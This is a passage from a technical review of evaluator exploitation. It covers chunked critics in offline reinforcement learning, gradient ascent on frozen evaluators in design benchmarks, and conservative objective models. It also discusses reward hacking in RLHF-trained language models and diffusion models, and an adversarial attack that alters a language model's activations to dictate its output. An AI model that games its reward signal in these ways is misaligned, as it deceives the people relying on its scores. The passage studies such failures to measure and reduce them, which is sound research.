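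$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_{t+h-1} + \gamma^h Q'(s_{t+h}, \text{next chunk}).$$

An error therefore passes through fewer predictions on its way back from a distant reward. Song and colleagues note that with chunks of $h$ actions, the factor by which errors build up falls from $1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma^h)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it falls from 100 to about 20 for chunks of 5 actions and to 4.5 for chunks of 25.

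A critic that scores single actions could also use several recorded rewards in its target. But those rewards depend on the later actions in the data, which may be worse than the ones the controller would choose. A chunked critic avoids this problem because it receives the whole sequence of actions.

However, a chunked critic can mistake luck for skill. Suppose a ball rolls left or right at random, and a person watches it and then reaches the correct way. In the recordings, every chunk that ends with reaching left succeeds, so the critic gives it a high score. A robot that commits to the same chunk before the ball moves will succeed only half the time. Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, analyse this kind of error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the probabilities of later states and actions in the data and those that result from repeating the recorded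 actions without looking. For rewards between 0 and 1, the critic's error for a controller that copies the recorded chunks is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^h)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $h = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives an error of about 17 on a scale whose maximum is 100. Li and colleagues proved that the error can be this large in either direction. The formula does not depend on the number of torques, so a chunked critic can badly overestimate a controller even if each action is a single number.

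Developers often train chunked critics offline, where no new data can correct the critics' errors, so they need ways to keep the controller close to the recorded actions. Li and colleagues first train a model to copy the data. For each decision, this model proposes typically 32 candidates, and the controller uses the one with the highest predicted return. They also train the critic on long chunks while the controller outputs only a short one. A second critic estimates the best score the short chunk could reach if a good continuation followed. The controller uses this second critic's scores to choose between the candidates, so the scored output stays small.

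The table gives success rates in percent on difficult simulated tasks, with the best settings for each method. The first two methods use critics that score single actions.

| Task | Single actions, one recorded reward | Single actions, several recorded rewards | Chunks of equal length for critic and controller | Long critic chunks, short controller chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 47 | 93 | 20 | 98 |
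| Four cubes | 0 | 27 | 35 | 92 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 9 | 0 | 34 |
| Humanoid in a maze | 0 | 95 | 48 | 92 |
| 4 × 5 puzzle | 19 | 93 | 20 | 96 |
| 4 × 6 puzzle | 19 | 91 | 28 | 83 |

Shortening the controller's output helped on every task. Li and colleagues attribute this to long outputs being hard for a controller to learn and to the robot being unable to react while carrying them out, though the longer outputs may also have allowed more exploitation. When they kept the long output but had the robot carry out only the first part of it, success in the humanoid maze rose from 48 to 80 percent. On the other tasks it rose by at most 13 percentage points, so the inability to react explains only part of the difference.

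Song and colleagues avoid the larger output by having the controller and its critic handle single actions, while a separate chunked critic guides that critic during training. In a small gridworld with noise added to the training targets, this setup gave more accurate predictions than either kind of critic alone.

Im and colleagues follow the gradient of a chunked critic. Penalising departures from the data worked only when they tuned the penalty carefully, because success rates dropped sharply on either side of the best strength. Their alternative resembles training through an image generator's latent. One model learns to turn random numbers into chunks like those in the data, and the controller chooses which numbers to give it. Without a limit, the controller chose larger and larger numbers, which the model had rarely seen and could turn into unrealistic chunks. The researchers therefore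 fixed the numbers' overall magnitude. On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method succeeded more often than models that only copied demonstrations, so following the critic improved actual performance.

The latent has as many numbers as the chunk, so fixing its norm removes only one dimension. The method's protection probably comes from making unusual chunks hard to produce, as with the image generators whose reachable directions differed greatly in strength.

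Longer chunks could make overestimation either better or worse. If the extra overestimate from following the critic grows like $\sqrt{h}$, as it would for equal sign steps on a linear critic, the slower build-up of errors more than makes up for it:

| Actions per chunk | Extra overestimate per decision | Build-up factor at γ = 0.99 | Total overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 20 | 46 |
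| 25 | 5 | 4.5 | 22 |

This calculation doesn't account for data coverage. As $h$ grows, the data cover a rapidly shrinking share of the possible chunks, so errors on chunks unlike those in the data could increase much faster than $\sqrt{h}$.

None of the experiments described here measured how overestimation changes with chunk length. Li and colleagues compared success rates, and Im and colleagues used only chunks of five actions. A direct test would vary the chunk length while keeping the robot, data and method of choosing actions the same, and would compare predicted with actual returns, as Fujimoto and colleagues did for single actions.

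## Design tasks and other comparisons where output size varies

Image generators and controllers differ in too many ways besides output dimension for a fair comparison, but design problems allow a closer one. Researchers fit an evaluator to records of past designs, such as DNA sequences or robot bodies, and then follow its gradient to improve new designs. They have used the same procedure on designs of 32 numbers and designs of more than 18,000. The results show no clear trend with dimension, but the tasks also differ in their data and in how the researchers measure the true objective.

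### Other differences between images and control

| | Image generator | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Usually frozen | Usually keeps learning from new returns |
| Evaluator's training data | A limited set of ratings, spread thinly over the possible pictures | Many recorded steps, over a few torques |
| Starting point | A pretrained model that already makes realistic pictures | Usually random weights |
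| Limits on the output | The pixel range and, in many models, the decoder | The torque limits |
| End of training | After a set number of steps, or when pictures start to look worse | Usually after a set number of steps |

Evaluators could look easier to exploit with image generators because the evaluator is frozen, and with controllers because of bootstrapping. A pretrained generator's outputs start close to the evaluator's data, which should delay exploitation. But the generator also has less room to improve, so the evaluator's errors may account for more of the rise in its score.

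The amount of data and the stopping rule can determine whether a team sees exploitation. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments on language models in which the true reward rose, then fell as training continued. The peak's position depended on the evaluator's size, the amount of preference data and the strength of the KL penalty. A team that stopped before the peak would see real improvement and miss the exploitation that would appear with further training on the same evaluator.

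An evaluator's reliability depends on which outputs its training data covers, as well as on how much data there is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that an evaluator may predict existing labels well and still be unreliable in the parts of the output space where training will push the model.

These comparisons can also differ in training method, which two papers link to reward hacking without reference to output dimension. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes reward hacking in diffusion models mainly to giving every denoising step the same final reward. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) links the possible gain from hacking to the number of directions in which a model's weights can move freely.

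### Gradient ascent on a frozen evaluator

Engineers often have records of past designs but can't afford to test many new ones, for example when each test means making a protein in a laboratory. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe a common approach. Developers train a network to predict the measured value of each recorded design, then freeze it. Starting from a recorded design $x_0$, they repeat

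$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x r(x_t)$$

and propose the last design. The evaluator is always frozen, and the gradient acts directly on the design, so the reachable dimension equals the output dimension. This removes two of the main differences between images and control.

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compares methods on eight such tasks. After a method proposes its designs, an oracle gives their true scores. For robots the oracle is a simulator, and for DNA sequences it is a table of laboratory measurements for every possible sequence. For superconductors and drug molecules it is another learned model, which the researchers trained on more data than the evaluator receives.

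In the Hopper task, one design is the full set of 5,126 weights in the robot's controller, and the evaluator predicts the return from these weights alone. Hopper's usual critic scores only three torques at a time. When a design consists of choices, such as the letters of a DNA sequence, the evaluator receives one number for each option at each position, so a drug molecule with 31 positions and 591 options at each becomes 18,321 numbers.

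The simplest method, naive gradient ascent, starts from the 128 best designs in the dataset and takes 200 steps from each. In the table, 0 is the worst value in a larger hidden dataset and 1 is the best. The median for Hopper comes from *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021).

| Task | Numbers in one design | Designs in the dataset | Best recorded score | Best of 128 after ascent | Median after ascent |
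|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 32 | 32,898 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 40 | 50,000 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 56 | 25,009 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |
| Ant robot body | 60 | 25,009 | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 21,263 | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| Neural network architecture | 320 | 1,771 | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| Hopper controller | 5,126 | 3,200 | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 |
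| Drug molecule | 18,321 | 1,093 | 0.605 | 0.307 | – |

(The published median for drug molecules, −1.77, must be on another scale. The oracle for that task averages recorded values, so it can't score a design below the worst recorded one.)

There is no clear trend with dimension. The best score roughly halved for Ant bodies, which are described by 60 numbers, and for drug molecules, which are described by 18,321. Ascent started from the best recorded designs, so these falls mean that following the evaluator made good designs worse. The best score rose for superconductors, which are described by 86 numbers. D'Kitty and Ant are the most closely matched tasks, with almost the same dimension, equally large datasets and a simulator as the oracle, yet D'Kitty's best score barely changed.

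The result on Hopper depends on which designs we count. The best design scored slightly above the best recorded controller, but the median score is the lowest in the table. A developer who could test all 128 controllers would call the run a success, but a developer who could test only one, picked at random, would probably get a very poor controller.

The procedure itself should have favoured a trend with dimension. The researchers rescaled each number in the continuous designs to a standard deviation of 1 and multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{d}$. For a linear evaluator with random weights, this makes the gain per step grow like $\sqrt{d}$, as it does with sign steps. The multiplier was nearly ten times as large for Hopper as for D'Kitty.

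Differences in how much of the design space the data covers could easily hide or imitate such a trend. The dataset for 8-letter DNA contains half of all possible sequences, while the one for 10-letter DNA contains about 5 percent. The best score rose by 0.54 with 8 letters and by 0.19 with 10, although the designs differ in size by only eight numbers. The 3,200 Hopper controllers are snapshots from 32 training runs. Each controller has 5,126 weights, so there are too few controllers for the data to vary in every direction, and at least 1,927 directions have no variation.

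The oracles also score bad designs differently. A simulator gives a very low score to a robot that can't walk, whereas a model that averages recorded values may still give a ruined superconductor a moderate score. The true objectives also differ in sensitivity. Slightly changing the angle of one of D'Kitty's legs can ruin an otherwise good robot, so even a small error in the evaluator can lead to a much worse design.

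Changing the evaluator raised scores substantially at a fixed output size. When the researchers trained five evaluators and followed the lowest of their predictions, the best score after ascent rose from 0.293 to 0.479 for Ant and from 0.307 to 0.653 for the drug molecules. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from errors that the five networks did not share.

### Conservative objective models

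Trabucco and colleagues changed how the evaluator learns. During training, they take recorded designs, improve them with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current evaluator, and train the evaluator to score the results lower. This alone could also drag down the scores of ordinary designs, so they push the scores of recorded designs up at the same time. The evaluator minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(r(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ascent}}[r(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[r(x)]\Big),$$

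where $y$ is a design's measured value and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the caution. If $\alpha$ is too small, the evaluator still overrates unfamiliar designs. If it is too large, nothing outside the data looks worth trying. The researchers therefore adjust $\alpha$ automatically to keep the average gap between the two groups' scores below a fixed limit.

Ascent on the finished evaluator also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where the evaluator was trained to give cautious scores. Trabucco and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the average predicted score of the designs found this way is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true objective and the evaluator are smooth, and it uses a simplified model of how neural networks learn.

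The method resembles adversarial training. But Trabucco and colleagues argue that training an evaluator to ignore small changes may not work for design, because a small change can ruin a design.

| Task | Numbers in one design | Best of 128, naive | Best of 128, conservative | Median, naive | Median, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Kitty robot body | 56 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
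| Ant robot body | 60 | 0.293 | 0.944 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 0.518 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Hopper controller | 5,126 | 1.035 | 2.056 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

Across seven tasks, the best conservative designs averaged 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, and only the conservative method beat the best recorded design on every task. But the benefit doesn't rise with output dimension. The median score rose more for the two robot bodies than for the Hopper controller, and conservatism made results worse on superconductors, where naive ascent already worked. Kuba, Abbeel and Levine (2024) criticise the method in *Cliqueformer* for limiting how much designs can improve.

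A conservative evaluator also makes the stopping rule less important. Naive ascent could reach good designs if someone chose the right number of steps by hand, but the true score soon fell after that. The score stayed high with the conservative evaluator. The single limit of 200 steps in *Design-Bench* may therefore have stopped some naive runs near their peak and others long after it.

### When evaluator and oracle part in DNA design

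Final scores don't show when exploitation began. Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, tracked both the evaluator's and the oracle's scores while training a generator to design short DNA sequences that make genes more active. The generator writes a sequence one letter at a time and learns from the evaluator's scores, not its gradient. They trained the evaluator on half of the data, leaving out the top 5 percent of sequences, and used a similar network trained on the full data as the oracle.

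In a single run on 80-letter yeast sequences, the evaluator's and oracle's scores both rose at first. At about round 80, the evaluator's score jumped and kept rising, while the oracle's spiked briefly and then fell. The oracle is also a learned model and may share some of the evaluator's errors, so the real gap could be larger.

Yang and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, expecting it to fail, but it did surprisingly well. In one test they used human sequences of 200 letters and evaluators trained only on sequences below the 60th percentile. Gradient ascent ranked first of six methods for liver cells, fifth for blood cells and last for nerve cells, based on the oracle's average score for each method's 16 best sequences. The output dimension is 800 numbers in all three tasks, so it can't explain these differences.

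With some evaluators, the oracle's score still rose and then fell during gradient ascent while the evaluator's score kept rising. Yang and colleagues don't know why gradient ascent did not do much worse overall. They suggest that the data, or how they divided it, may explain this.

### Artificial tasks of different sizes

Kuba and colleagues come closest to testing dimension directly, using artificial tasks with 11, 31, 41 and 61 numbers per design. Naive ascent scored 0.00 at all four sizes. The score of conservative objective models fell from 0.66 on the smallest task to 0.25 on the largest. This fits the dimension argument, but the larger tasks may also have been harder to learn, which would have made the evaluators less accurate.

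In another experiment, Kuba and colleagues compared two evaluators on the same task. One could combine all its inputs in any way, while the other added up separate scores for small groups of learned features. The second fitted the data only slightly better but led to much better designs. Two evaluators with the same output dimension and similar accuracy on ordinary data can therefore give very different results when someone optimises against them.

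Their explanation is that if the true objective is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of numbers, the data only need to cover the combinations within each group. Suppose a design has ten on-off switches that affect the result in five separate pairs. The data then need to include the four settings of each pair, not all 1,024 settings of the ten switches. If this is right, and the evaluator has the same structure as the objective, the size of the groups matters more than the total number of outputs.

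None of these studies varies output dimension while holding the evaluator's accuracy fixed. Kim and colleagues note that researchers can define artificial objectives with any number of inputs and calculate the true values exactly, so such a test is feasible. Researchers could train the evaluators for larger tasks on more data until every evaluator predicted new designs equally well, then measure how far each design has to move before the evaluator's score diverges from the true value.

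### Control over a language model's output

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) varied the number of dimensions over a wide range, although in attacks rather than in training. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called activations. In the models Fort tested, each list had 512 to 2,560 numbers. Fort altered the activations of the first tokens in a text to make the model continue with a randomly chosen sequence.

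The longest continuation the attack could dictate grew in proportion to the number of activations it changed. Using only some of the numbers in each list shortened the continuation proportionally. Across eight models, the attack had to change about 15 to 48 activations to dictate one token.

This growth is faster than the √d rule predicts for a single score, but Fort instead measured how many separate outputs an attacker can choose, without a set limit on the size of the changes.

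Fort sees the results as support for the idea that adversarial examples arise when a model has many more input dimensions than output dimensions. An evaluator is an extreme case, since it turns a whole picture into one score. But if one score is about as hard to control as one token, controlling it would take only a few dozen of the picture's hundreds of thousands of numbers, and the rest would add little. Fort's experiments can't settle this, because they measure control over a model's output, not errors in an evaluator's score.
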